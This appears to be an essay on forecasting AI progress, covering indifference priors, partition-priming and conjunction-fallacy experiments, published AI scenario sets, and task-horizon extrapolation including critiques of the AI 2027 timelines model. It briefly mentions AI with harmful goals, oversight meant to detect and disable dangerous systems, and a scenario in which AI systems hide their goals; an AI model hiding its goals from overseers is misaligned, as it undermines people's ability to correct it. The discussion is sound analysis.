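Suppose someone adds that every bloxor is exactly one of greeblic, mulvic or trennish. A person who knows nothing about bloxors is just as ignorant about each of these three possibilities. If she gives each a probability of 50%, the total is 150%, so a set of bets known as a Dutch book would lose her money whatever bloxors are like.

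Alexander could answer that she is no longer totally uncertain, because she knows there are three rivals, and should now say one-third. That makes her numbers consistent. But her probability for "greeblic" has dropped from 50% to 33% because of two more words, and it would drop to 25% if she learned that "mulvic" has two varieties. The 50% came from dividing the possibilities into greeblic and everything else, which is one of many ways to divide them.

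The rule is reasonable when a statement and its opposite are interchangeable, for instance when a coin flip decides which one to ask about. Few real questions are like that. We understand the words in "AI will cause human extinction", and Alexander doesn't apply his rule to it. His estimate was 33%, which he says he reached by thinking about the question a lot. His rule is more useful for pressing Cowen to give reasons than for producing probabilities.

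Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, shows how far repeated use of the 50% rule can move an estimate of AI risk. He starts from a model by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, in which humanity can survive in four ways. Technical barriers may stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people may ban the research. If neither happens, the AI's goals may be harmless, or people may reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. If each safeguard has a 50% chance of working when those before it have failed, the chance that all four fail is 6.25%:

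0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625

Grossi then divides the last safeguard, oversight, into methods that rely on well-behaved AI and methods that don't. The first kind can't work if the AI's goals are harmful, so he cuts the chance of successful oversight from 50% to 25%, which raises the chance of disaster to 9.4%. When he also separates out oversight that works by banning powerful AI, the chance of disaster rises to 10.4%.

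Grossi gets the opposite effect by adding a catch-all class for ways to survive that nobody has thought of. Giving this class a 50% chance halves the original risk to 3.1%. If it contains four unknown ways to survive, each with a 50% chance, the risk falls to 0.39%. The highest of these figures is 27 times the lowest, though all of them are based on indifference. Someone could also reject his first step by asking again how likely oversight is once harmless goals have failed, and answering 50%. Grossi accepts that the principle is controversial, and concludes that there is no sensible basis for assigning the catch-all class any probability.

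### Counting the goals an AI might have

lewikee's objection to equal odds on the five worlds, which rested on how many possible goals conflict with what people want, is a *counting argument*. Such arguments conclude that a powerful AI will probably be dangerous unless something selects strongly for harmless goals.

In 2024 the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied that such counts are no evidence of danger. They applied the same reasoning to ordinary neural networks. Among all the input-output patterns that fit a network's training examples, far more go wrong on new examples than get them right. Judging by these counts, we would expect trained networks to fail almost always on new examples, but they often do well because training doesn't pick patterns at random.

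Defenders of counting say Belrose and Pope counted the wrong things. Training adjusts a network's internal numbers, and far more settings of those numbers correspond to simple patterns than to complicated ones. Counting settings gives the correct prediction that networks will often cope with new examples. A defender can then argue that many simple goals would produce good behaviour in training, but people would be happy with only a few of them. Some defenders add that harmless goals have a tiny share under almost any measure, unless the measure is designed to favour them. This reply counts measures instead of goals, so it raises the same question about what to count.

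Suppose, for illustration, that one possible goal in a million is harmless, and that training favours harmless goals by a factor of a million. These factors cancel, so the chance of a harmless AI is 50%. If training favours harmless goals by a factor of ten million, the chance is 91%, and if by a factor of a hundred thousand, it is 9%. The rarity of harmless goals matters because it determines how selective training has to be. But training routinely finds things that are extremely rare among all the possibilities, such as a network that plays chess well. Nearly all of the disagreement is about how strongly training selects for the goals people intend, and we can learn more about that from experiments on trained models than from any list of goals.

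### How people's answers follow the list

People who have never heard of the principle of indifference still lean towards equal shares. In *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* (2003), the psychologists Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich asked about the same event in two ways. "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?" suggests two possibilities, yes and no, while "Will the hottest day of the week be Sunday?" suggests seven, one for each day. The answers should be identical, but people who got the first kind of question tended to give higher probabilities.

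Ninety-four people answered three questions of this type. When the wording suggested a longer list, 49% of answers matched the equal share exactly or nearly, compared with 19% for the yes-or-no wording.

Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of the experiments with 603 Americans online. Each person saw either the yes-or-no wordings or the others:

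| Question | Equal share, yes-or-no and longer list | 2003 result | 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will Sunday be the hottest day? (median) | 50% and 14% | — | 24% and 15% |
| Will the hottest day be a weekday? (mean) | 50% and 71% | 61% and 72% | 57% and 67% |
| Will this applicant get one of 10 jobs for 100 people? (median) | 50% and 10% | 40% and 23% | 70% and 50% |
| Share who preferred $50 if one named stock rose most of 30 to a certain $10 | 50% and 3% | 23% and 11% | 21% and 24% |

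The longer wording raised the answers to the weekday question, which is evidence against the simpler explanation that it just made events sound less likely. The job question matters most for forecasting, because people also had some real information from part of a recommendation letter, and the wording still moved the median by 20 percentage points.

Ding and Feldman mostly found smaller effects than the original study, and none for the choice between $50 and $10. In 2003 some participants received real money according to their choice, while in 2025 everyone got a fixed payment, which may explain part of the difference. They also found no reliable overall effect on answers about the probability that the same stock would rise most. About 41% of these answers fell between 0% and 8% with either wording, so many people may have thought of all 30 stocks in both cases. There was some sign of an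 effect among people who answered this question first, which is slim evidence that practice on similar questions weakens the bias.

Professional analysts usually divide the possibilities into classes before they ask anyone for probabilities. In *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005), Fox and Robert Clemen found that people's answers lean towards giving each of the analyst's classes an equal share. They suggest that people start from equal shares and then adjust too little for what they know. The bias shrank as people knew more about the subject, but experts in decision analysis also showed it. In *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation* (2005), Fox, Ratner and Lieb found a similar pattern when people divided money or chose between products, though it was weaker among people with relevant experience or strong preferences.

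The problem remains when people give a range instead of a single number. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found that people's lower and upper limits also depended on the number of classes into which the possibilities were divided.

People can fall into the same habit when they get news about AI. Fox and Levav, in *Partition–Edit–Count*, found that people often judge a probability after new information by crossing out the possibilities it excludes and counting the rest. A reader of the OECD list who does this after deciding in 2027 that progress hasn't stalled would give the other three classes a third each. But the evidence that convinced her, such as a much better model, probably also made acceleration more likely compared with slowing, and counting ignores this.

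### When experts imagine more futures

Scenario exercises encourage people to imagine futures they would otherwise neglect. This can correct overconfidence, but it can also go too far. Tetlock and Lebow (2001) studied this in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*. In one experiment, professional observers of world politics looked back at the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and judged how likely a peaceful ending and a more violent one had been at successive points.

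The two probabilities added up to only slightly more than 100% when the experts judged all the violent endings as one class, but to well over 100% when they judged six kinds of violent ending separately. Each ending seemed believable once they had thought about it, and they didn't take enough probability away from the others. Tetlock later found the same problem in forecasts about Canada and Japan. Experts who drew on many ideas were usually better forecasters than those with one big theory, but the problem was worse among them.

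Rescaling the numbers to add up to 100% removes only part of the distortion. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that progress accelerates and 60% to everything else. She then reads three stories of how it could accelerate and gives them 25%, 20% and 15%, which brings her total to 120%. Dividing every number by 1.2 brings the total back to 100%, but acceleration now has 50%, when it should have stayed at 40% if the stories contained no new evidence.

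A better check is to ask about the same outcome under two different divisions. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* treats a stated probability as a mixture of what a person believes about an event and the equal share. Suppose equal shares have a 30% weight in a forecaster's answers, and that without them she would give acceleration 10%. With the OECD's four classes, she would say 14.5%:

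0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 25% = 14.5%

If two variants replace acceleration on the list, their combined equal share is 40%, and her answers for them would add up to 19%. Somebody who knew only her answers could work backwards to her underlying estimate. The equal share rose by 15 percentage points and her answer by 4.5, so she gives the equal share a weight of 30%. Removing its effect leaves her underlying estimate of 10%. This calculation assumes that the weight is the same both times and that she doesn't adjust her second answer to match her first. Even when those assumptions fail, a large gap between the two answers suggests that the way the list is divided is affecting the forecast.

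## Dividing up the range of outcomes

The probabilities people give depend on how the outcomes are listed, so a forecaster should decide how to divide the outcomes before anyone assigns probabilities. Published scenarios make a poor starting list because each follows only one path, while a forecast has to cover all possible paths. For example, a planner estimating the chance that AI can do a month's work by the end of 2030 needs to count every way that could happen, including those too ordinary for anyone to write a scenario about.

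### Why detail makes a story less likely

A story can't be more probable than any one of its parts. This is the *conjunction rule*:

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

Every future in which A and B both happen is also a future in which B happens, whether or not A and B are related.

Here is an invented story about AI in five steps. Each step has an 80% chance, provided that all the earlier ones have happened:

| Step | Chance that the story has held so far |
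|---|---|
| Investors keep paying for larger training runs | 80% |
| Chip factories and power stations keep up | 64% |
| AI agents take over most AI research | 51% |
| The best task horizon passes one working year by the end of 2030 | 41% |
| The US government takes control of the leading AI company | 33% |

Each step in the story seems very likely on its own, but the whole story has only a one-in-three chance of happening. Adding that the takeover happens in a December snowstorm makes the story more vivid but much less likely.

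People often judge a specific outcome to be more likely than a broader one that includes it, as Tversky and Kahneman (1983) showed in a series of experiments in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. In the best known, they described Linda as 31, single, outspoken and very bright, a former philosophy student who had cared deeply about discrimination. They then asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second answer, which cannot be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

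When another group rated each description separately on a nine-point scale, 82% still gave the longer one a higher rating. Separate ratings make it less natural to take "bank teller" to mean one who isn't a feminist, which may be how the earlier students read it. Asking people which description they would bet on cut the error rate to 56%. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the mistake on the rating scale.

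A test at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982 is closer to AI scenarios. Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland *and* the same suspension. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events.

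Each forecaster saw only one version, so none gave contradictory answers, but the averages can't both be right. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people start from how likely the effect would be *if* the cause occurred, and that this higher number raises their estimate of the chance that both happen. An invasion of Poland made a diplomatic break easy to picture. In the same way, a stall in AI progress caused by a collapse in investment may seem more likely than a stall from any cause.

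### The opposite mistake

Someone who has learned this lesson can overdo it by listing everything that has to go right, giving each item a probability and multiplying. Suppose she looks at each of the five steps above on its own, gives each one 50%, and arrives at 3%:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.03

This is correct only if the steps are independent. If investors keep paying for training runs, though, that money also pays for chips and power stations, and success at each stage attracts more of it. Suppose that once the first step has happened, each later one has a 90% chance. The story's probability is then 33%, about ten times her answer:

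0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.33

Even a correct product gives only the probability of that story. Going back to the table, the horizon passes one working year along the described path with a probability of 41%. In the other 59% of futures the path breaks somewhere earlier, perhaps because investors lose patience, but researchers might still find a cheaper training method. If the horizon passes one year in 30% of those futures, its overall chance is 59%:

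0.41 + 0.59 × 0.30 = 0.59

Tversky and Kahneman warn that judging probabilities by means of scenarios favours outcomes that follow from a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, over equally probable outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as a careful plan failing. A slowdown in AI may be of the second kind, since a recession, a war over Taiwan, a serious accident or a shortage of data could each cause one. If there were ten independent causes, each with a 5% chance, the chance of at least one would be 40%, though none would make a convincing scenario. Tversky and Kahneman still consider scenarios useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible.

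### *AI 2027* as a single path

*AI 2027* is the most widely read example of a single detailed path. It opens with AI companies building reliable software engineering agents and then, by January 2027, agents that automate AI research. The story later splits into two endings. Inference Magazine's review, also titled *AI 2027*, predicts slower progress and calls the scenario "the forecast".

*Introducing AI 2027* gives two reasons for keeping the scenario's date after Kokotajlo's median had slipped to 2028: 2027 was still his single most likely year, and changing the date would have been annoying.

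Kokotajlo later gave a 27% chance that AI matching top experts will exist by the end of 2028. By the conjunction rule, he can't consistently give a higher probability to any story in which such a system exists by then. The probability must be far lower for a story that also specifies what governments and rival companies do each month.

Reboot's *The future is constructed not predicted* accuses the scenario's writers of making its near-term events look inevitable by combining a very specific narrative with their credentials as forecasters. They published their doubts about the date, which is evidence against any intent to mislead. But the Istanbul experiment suggests that detail can make a story seem more probable, even to professionals, so many readers probably came away more convinced than the writers were.

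Kokotajlo has a reasonable case for writing this way. He told the interviewer Jasmine Sun about an exercise in which some people wrote about a day in the life of a character in 2035, while he and others wrote stories that started from the present and attached dates to events. Readers can check a dated story event by event as the years pass and say exactly where they stop believing it, both of which are harder with a probability distribution. But a dated story can mislead readers who mistake its one path for the whole range of outcomes.

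### How authors choose a set of scenarios

A set of several scenarios looks more like a division of the future, but its authors usually choose it for other purposes. GO-Science explains how it made its first set for 2030, in 2023, with the help of more than 70 experts. The team picked five uncertainties: capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics. For each it described two extreme but plausible outcomes. Taking one end of each gives 32 combinations:

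2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32

The team then tested each outcome against every other and removed combinations that were implausible or inconsistent, which left 13. The experts voted for the five of these they judged most diverse and informative.

Only the cut from 32 combinations to 13 depends on probability, and it removes only the most implausible ones. Voting for diversity can even leave likely futures underrepresented. Suppose three of the 13 combinations are nearly the same and have a 15% chance each. Voters who want variety will keep only one of them. The published set then contains one scenario with a 15% chance, and readers can't tell from it that futures of that general kind have a combined chance of 45%.

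For the 2026 edition, GO-Science made job losses a sixth uncertainty and added the Augmented Growth scenario, partly to balance risks with opportunities. That balance helps officials who use the scenarios for training, but it isn't evidence that a boom is likely. In Take-Off, the only scenario with the fastest progress, AI systems hide their goals and the United States and China neglect safety in an arms race. The set therefore has no scenario that combines equally fast progress with well-behaved systems.

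The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, reduced 25 factors to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI agents can make AI research at least three times as fast. These questions have 512 possible sets of answers. CFG discarded the sets it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into about ten scenarios.

The futures CFG discarded include the case where anyone can download powerful AI models and no large-scale misuse follows. CFG left it out "not because it is unlikely", but because futures with misuse matter more to policymakers and it wanted a manageable number of scenarios. Someone who sees a 60% chance that such models will be available, and an even chance of avoiding large-scale misuse if they are, would give the omitted case a 30% probability. CFG considered assigning likelihoods to the scenarios but decided against it.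 Its report, *The future of AI*, calls them "thought-provoking, diverse jumping-off points".

This approach suits the purpose of scenario planning. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* explains that the various scenario planning methods all evaluate strategies across several plausible futures. A government learns most about a policy from futures that strain it in different ways, just as an engineer tests a bridge against flood, wind and overloaded lorries whether or not they are equally common.

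### Similar worlds with different endings

Daniel Paleka raised another objection in a comment on Aaronson and Barak's five worlds. Aaronson and Barak group worlds by outcome and describe each group by a typical member. These typical members are very different from each other, so the groups look well separated. But two worlds that differ only by one person's decision might end completely differently. Paleka concluded that sorting worlds by outcome gives people nothing to act on.

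*AI 2027* illustrates his point, since its two endings share an opening and diverge over whether to slow AI development. Someone who saw the whole opening come true would still not know which ending to expect.

This is a good argument against using outcome classes to decide what to do next, because that decision requires knowing what causes each outcome. Forecasters can still give the classes probabilities. A coin toss that lands heads may differ from one that lands tails by only a tiny movement of the thumb, yet each result has a probability of one half. But forecasters should expect some scenarios to fit more than one class, and shouldn't treat early signs of a scenario as proof of how it will end.

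### Building the partition

In the same comment thread, Aaronson suggested that his worlds are points on a continuum, so that a sufficiently extreme Futurama is effectively Singularia. Somebody would have to decide where the boundary between them lies. Boundaries are much easier to set for a measurable quantity, such as the 50% task horizon of the best AI system on software tasks at the end of 2030.

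The *outer bounds* should exclude only what is practically impossible, so the ends of a scenario team's scales are not suitable. GO-Science notes that the ends of its own scales are not absolute limits, and that even its lowest capability score means AI substantially better than today's. A plateau that began in 2026 would therefore fall outside all five of its scenarios. For the horizon, the lower bound can be zero.

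An upper bound is harder to find. CFG, citing Epoch AI, expects physical limits to cap the largest training run feasible by 2030 at about 10²⁹ arithmetic operations. That is about 220 times the largest run it counts for 2024, or just under eight doublings. Funding may limit runs to a smaller size. Extrapolating the 89-day trend to the end of 2030 requires nearly 20 doublings of the horizon. If each doubling of computing power produced one doubling of the horizon, most of the growth would have to come from better methods. This is a reason to doubt the most extreme extrapolations, but nobody knows how far methods can improve, so the top class has to stay open-ended.

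The *cut points* between ranges belong where a decision would change. With a horizon under one month, a software manager might give AI separate assignments and review each one. With a horizon of a year, she might hand over whole projects and hire differently, and a government might start to worry about what a small group could build in secret. These are rough guesses, since the horizon doesn't translate directly into jobs. A college planning a short programming course might instead want a cut at one week.

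#### What the forecaster didn't think of

A list of named futures also needs a catch-all class, and people tend to give it too little probability. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein studied this in *Fault Trees* (1978), using diagrams whose branches group the possible reasons a car might fail to start. They varied how the branches were arranged and which ones people saw.

If a branch is removed from the diagram, its probability should move to "all other problems". Suppose a driver would give 20% to the ignition, 15% to the starter and 10% to all other problems. If the ignition and starter branches are removed, she should give 45% to "all other problems". But *Fault Trees* reports in its summary that people were "quite insensitive" to what was missing. Splitting a branch in two also made people see that kind of fault as more important.

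Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the problem of the missing branches. People may fail to think of the missing causes, be unsure what "all other" covers, or trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. Any of these could affect readers of an official list of AI scenarios, and the third seems especially likely when a government publishes the list.

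These experiments show that people's answers depend on the diagram, but not which answer is right. Checking that would require records of why cars actually fail to start. No such records exist for AI in 2030, so a forecaster can't look up the correct probability for a catch-all class. She can at least list several outcomes that would belong in it before she assigns it a probability. Commenters on the five worlds, for example, quickly suggested people merging with machines and AI that keeps humans alive but miserable.

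Ranges of a number cover even outcomes that nobody foresaw. If an unexpected event halts AI research in 2028, the resulting horizon still falls into one of the ranges, and the open-ended top range includes growth beyond what any scenario describes. However, it may be that nobody can say what the horizon is. Nobody who starts a ten-year task now will finish it by the end of 2030, so testers would have to estimate the length of such tasks from the records of past projects. The simplest rule is to accept the best estimate from an independent group such as METR, and to cancel the forecast if no such group can make one. Under this rule, the ranges cover every case in which the forecast counts.

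### Four classes for the end of 2030

At 2,000 working hours a year, one working month is about 167 hours. Cuts at one month, one year and ten years produce four classes. The last column gives the average doubling time that would lead to each, starting from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026:

| Class | Task horizon at the end of 2030 | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Under one month | Less than 167 hours | More than 15 months |
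| One month to one year | 167 to 2,000 hours | 8 to 15 months |
| One to ten years | 2,000 to 20,000 hours | 5.4 to 8 months |
| Beyond ten years | More than 20,000 hours | Less than 5.4 months |

A horizon exactly on the boundary between two classes belongs to the longer one. The doubling times are approximate because the starting point is very uncertain. Reaching a horizon of exactly one month requires a doubling time of 12 months from the low end of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, or 40 months from the high end.

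The last step is to assign each published scenario to a class:

| Scenario | Class |
|---|---|
| Hobbs and colleagues: progress stalls or slows | Under one month |
| Hobbs and colleagues: progress continues | On the border at one month |
| Hobbs and colleagues: progress accelerates | Above one month, but otherwise unclear |
| GO-Science: Slow Burn, Open Frontier | Unclear, since AI writes nearly all code but struggles with long, open-ended tasks |
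| Aaronson and Barak: AI-Fizzle | Probably under one month |
| Aaronson and Barak: Futurama, AI-Dystopia | Unclear, but similar for both |
| Aaronson and Barak: Singularia, Paperclipalypse | Beyond ten years |
| *AI 2027* | Beyond ten years |

Some of these are judgement calls, because few authors had the task horizon in mind. Aaronson and Barak's five worlds cover only about three levels of capability, because two pairs of worlds differ mainly in whether things go well for people. Anyone forecasting human welfare would need to divide the outcomes differently.

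A class is at least as probable as all the mutually exclusive scenarios inside it combined, and usually much more probable, because it also contains every path that nobody described. No scenario in the table clearly belongs to the class from one to ten years, yet extrapolating METR's long-run doubling time of seven months gives a horizon in that class. A forecaster working only from the published scenarios could easily give the class almost no probability.

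## Putting probabilities on the outcomes

A forecaster can assign probabilities to the four classes of task horizon for the end of 2030 by counting how often similar things have happened, extending a measured trend, or modelling what drives the trend. The worked forecast below uses all three methods. Its inputs are illustrative, and readers can substitute their own in a spreadsheet.

### Base rates and comparison classes

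A *base rate* is how often something has happened in a class of similar cases. Suppose the family with the new kitchen wants to know the chance that the work will run late. Of the builder's last 40 kitchens, 10 ran late, so the base rate is 25%. But eight of the 40 were in houses more than a century old, like the family's, and six of those ran late, a base rate of 75%. The smaller class is more like the family's case but has only eight kitchens, and the records don't show which class to use.

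With advanced AI there is a further problem. AGI has never existed, so its frequency so far is zero, and a forecast of zero would be foolish. Laplace's *rule of succession* deals with such cases. If something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the rule gives this chance that it will happen in the next one:

(*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

Under Laplace's rule of succession, someone who has seen the sun rise on each of three days would give a fourth sunrise a probability of 4/5. If she used only the observed frequency, she would give it a probability of 1. The rule adds two imaginary days to her observations, one with a sunrise and one without. Laplace derived it by assuming that, before the first observation, every value of the unknown chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

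Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applied the rule to AGI. He counted each year since the field's founding workshop at Dartmouth in 1956 as a trial, which made 64 failures by 2020. The rule then gives a 1/66 chance of success in the next year. The chance of no AGI in any of the next 16 years is:

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 = 80%

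That leaves a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. Davidson worked this out in order to reject it. In 1956 there were no past trials, so the rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. The ten-year figure also depends on the length of a trial, dropping to 83% with two-year trials and rising to 99% with one-month trials. Equal shares cause the same problem here as they did with lists of scenarios, because nothing in the subject determines how to divide up time.

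#### Davidson's repair

Davidson's alternative is a *semi-informative prior*. A prior is a probability that someone holds before taking a particular piece of evidence into account. He keeps Laplace's way of learning from failure but replaces the 50% with a first-year chance based on comparison classes. If that chance is 1/*N*, then in his preferred version the chance of success in the next year, after *n* years of failure, is:

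1 ÷ (*N* + *n*)

Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2. Davidson used four comparison classes to choose a better value:

| Comparison class | Evidence | First-year chance | How informative he finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years | At least 1/3,000, with estimates of 1/300 and 1/50 | Most |
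| Developments that transformed work and society | Perhaps two in history | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Transformative technologies that people are trying to build now | Higher chances would imply that too many will arrive soon | Below 1/100 | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 open ones is solved each year | About 1/170 | Least |

The 11 successes are a biased sample because fields that failed aren't on the list. Davidson allowed for this in the lower of his two estimates, a first-year chance of 1/300, which he also used as his central value. It gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036, while 1/50 would give 12% and 1/1,000 would give 1.5%.

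The 64 years of failure reduce the yearly chance of AGI only from 1/300 to 1/364, because someone who expected the work to take centuries learns little from a few decades without success. Anyone who gives AGI a very low chance must therefore have thought it extremely hard from the start, or have evidence that Davidson's framework leaves out.

He also defined a trial in other ways, including as a fixed percentage increase in the computing power used to train the largest systems. Computing power was growing so fast that many more of these trials would fit into the years to 2036, which raised the central estimate from 4% to 15%. He then combined several versions, using weights he chose by intuition, and arrived at 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%.

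A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a visual guide to the framework, calls the framework useless because a "first trial" has no clear meaning and no sensible probability. Davidson's formula partly answers this objection, because a first-year chance of 1/300 also means an even chance of success within 299 years, and people can judge that without imagining how AI research looked in 1956. But the formula doesn't make 299 years any easier to defend than 100 or 1,000.

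The framework's bigger weakness is that it doesn't account for how good AI has become. Between 2020 and early 2026, AI went from completing tasks that take a person seconds to completing tasks that take a person 12 hours. With yearly trials, the framework counts 2021 to 2025 only as five more failures, which lower the yearly chance from 1/364 to 1/369. Davidson lists this omission and meant his figure as a starting point to which others would add such evidence. Forecasters now have so much of this evidence that the starting point matters little for 2030. Base rates are more useful for the narrower question of whether a trend that has run for several years is about to stop.

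### Extending the trend at an uncertain rate

The simplest forecast of the task horizon starts from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026 and applies an average doubling time of *d* months over the 58 months to the end of 2030:

horizon = 12 hours × 2^(58 ÷ *d*)

Growth doesn't have to be steady for this to hold, because only the total number of doublings matters. A single value of *d* gives a single horizon, so the forecaster needs a distribution for *d*.

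The *lognormal* distribution, in which the logarithm of a quantity follows a bell curve, is a common choice for quantities that can't be negative and may be several times larger or smaller than expected. The median here is 7 months, the long-run doubling time that Kwa and colleagues measured. The spread, or standard deviation of the natural logarithm, is 0.6, so one standard deviation multiplies or divides the doubling time by about 1.8. The 80% interval then runs from 3.2 to 15 months. The lower end is just above the 89 days (about 2.9 months) that METR measured for recent models, and the upper end is high enough to include growth at half the long-run rate, a doubling time of 14 months.

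To find the chance that the horizon passes a boundary, the forecaster works out how many doublings that would take and divides 58 months by the answer. For one working month, or 167 hours:

log₂(167 ÷ 12) = 3.8 doublings

58 ÷ 3.8 = 15.3 months per doubling

She then finds how many standard deviations this lies from the median on the logarithmic scale:

(ln 15.3 − ln 7) ÷ 0.6 = 1.30

In a bell curve, 90% of the probability lies below 1.30 standard deviations above the middle. The horizon therefore has a 90% chance of passing one month. The other two boundaries work in the same way:

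| Boundary | Doublings needed | Average doubling time | Standard deviations from the median | Chance of passing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 3.8 | 15.3 months | 1.30 | 90% |
| One year | 7.4 | 7.9 months | 0.19 | 58% |
| Ten years | 10.7 | 5.4 months | −0.43 | 33% |

The chance of each class is the difference between neighbouring boundaries. The next table gives the results, with a second column for a forecaster who expects a median doubling time of 5 months, between the long-run rate and the roughly four months of recent estimates:

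| Horizon at the end of 2030 | Median of 7 months | Median of 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| Under one month | 10% | 3% |
| One month to one year | 33% | 19% |
| One to ten years | 24% | 22% |
| Beyond ten years | 33% | 55% |

The second column adds up to 99% because of rounding. A two-month difference in the median moves 22 percentage points of probability into the top class. The two forecasters might have read the same papers and disagree only about whether the growth rate since 2024 will continue.

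The spread matters about as much as the median. With a median of 7 months, reducing the spread from 0.6 to 0.3 cuts the probability of the lowest class from 10% to under 1% and that of the highest from 33% to 20%, while the probability of the class from one to ten years nearly doubles to 45%. Forecasters can't determine the right spread by measurement. Ord argues in his essay for Forethought that people should keep their distributions for AI broad, since anyone with a narrow one must assume that many equally well-informed people are wrong. This is a good reason to avoid 0.3, but it doesn't show that 0.6 is right.

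Even with a spread of 0.6, the 80% interval for the horizon runs from about one working month to about 1,400 working years. The upper end follows from a doubling time of 3.2 months, which is slower than the 89-day rate. Anyone who rejects the upper end as absurd has to expect growth to slow or the measure to stop making sense.

#### When several curves fit the same past

The formula also assumes that an average doubling time describes the future well. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's early data. Both curves rose faster than an exponential and fitted the data almost equally well. By 2030, one reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

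titotal, a computational physicist, then drew six curves, each with an argument for favouring some data points over others. They put the arrival of AI that could take over the coding in AI research anywhere from mid-2026 to never. titotal endorsed none of the six. The steepest had the 80% horizon passing six weeks by the middle of 2026, which no published measurement supports, so events have begun to thin out the list. Choosing among the rest takes an argument about what drives progress.

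### Modelling what drives the trend

The AI Futures Project built such an argument into the timelines model that it published with *AI 2027* in April 2025. The model forecast when a *superhuman coder* would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of the model's two versions extended METR's 80% horizon from 15 minutes to the length that would mark such a coder. Two of the forecasters disagreed widely on that length, with Eli Lifland choosing ten years and Nikola Jurkovic six weeks.

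The model then added a feedback loop between better AI and faster research. To allow for uncertainty, the program drew a value for most inputs from a distribution, simulated the future and recorded the date. It repeated this many times, and the spread of dates was the forecast. This technique, *Monte Carlo simulation*, can combine more inputs than anyone could with a table of the bell curve, but the results are only as reliable as the inputs and the equations that connect them.

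#### titotal's criticism

About 40% of the model's weight was on a curve in which each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The horizon on such a curve becomes infinite after a fixed time, which is 45 months if the first doubling takes 4.5 months, whatever the starting horizon. titotal pointed out that the curve would produce a superhuman coder before the end of 2029 even if AI could only manage tasks lasting a nanosecond. One reader tested the full model by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. The early dates therefore come mainly from the assumed curve, and depend little on what AI can do now. Yet the model used a fixed 10% rather than a range of possible values.

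titotal also ran the feedback loop backwards. The equations implied that AI research in 2025 was going 66% faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%. The more complex version of the model had a different fault. Its documentation described fitting a curve to scores on a benchmark of AI research tasks, but the simulations used dates that the forecasters had entered by hand. A graph that members of the team shared as the model's prediction didn't come from the model either.

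#### The reply and the revision

The AI Futures Project paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the team blames a bug for much of the model's mismatch with the past. The team corrected all the mistakes that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found, and made a few changes of its own. Together, these revisions moved Lifland's median in the simpler version of the model from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

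The team kept the accelerating curve and now thinks it should have given it more weight. It argues that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, and the horizon can reach infinity in finite time only by growing faster than an exponential. It also argues that very long tasks depend mostly on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes, so extending the horizon from 1,000 years to 2,000 should be easier than extending it from one minute to two.

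The weak point is the infinite horizon. METR measures horizons by how often an AI succeeds, and an AI could beat every human at a thousand-year project and still fail at it more than half the time, as the original documentation acknowledged. titotal also questioned the curve's implication that an AI would go from thousand-year tasks to ten-thousand-year tasks in about five weeks, when computing power and data would barely change. The argument from planning skills is better because it doesn't require an infinite horizon, but it gives no reason to choose 10% rather than 3%.

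They also disagree about whether anyone should use such a model. titotal thinks people shouldn't base life decisions on a model with so little support, and would look for plans that work under extreme uncertainty. The team replies that someone deciding whether to go to law school, for example, has to assume something about when AI will be able to do legal work, and that an explicit guess is better than a hidden one. *The practical value of flawed models* makes a similar argument, accepting titotal's technical points but not the conclusions. But a formal model can also be worse than none. Paul Samuelson's economics textbook, for example, repeatedly projected that Soviet output would catch up with America's.

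titotal could find the faulty equation because the team had written it down and released the code. If the forecast had been a hunch, nobody could have found the two-year error. That is the best argument for building and publishing a model, but it is no reason to trust the first number the model produces. Lifland himself acknowledged that he had probably adjusted the inputs to some extent, without meaning to, to fit his existing beliefs.

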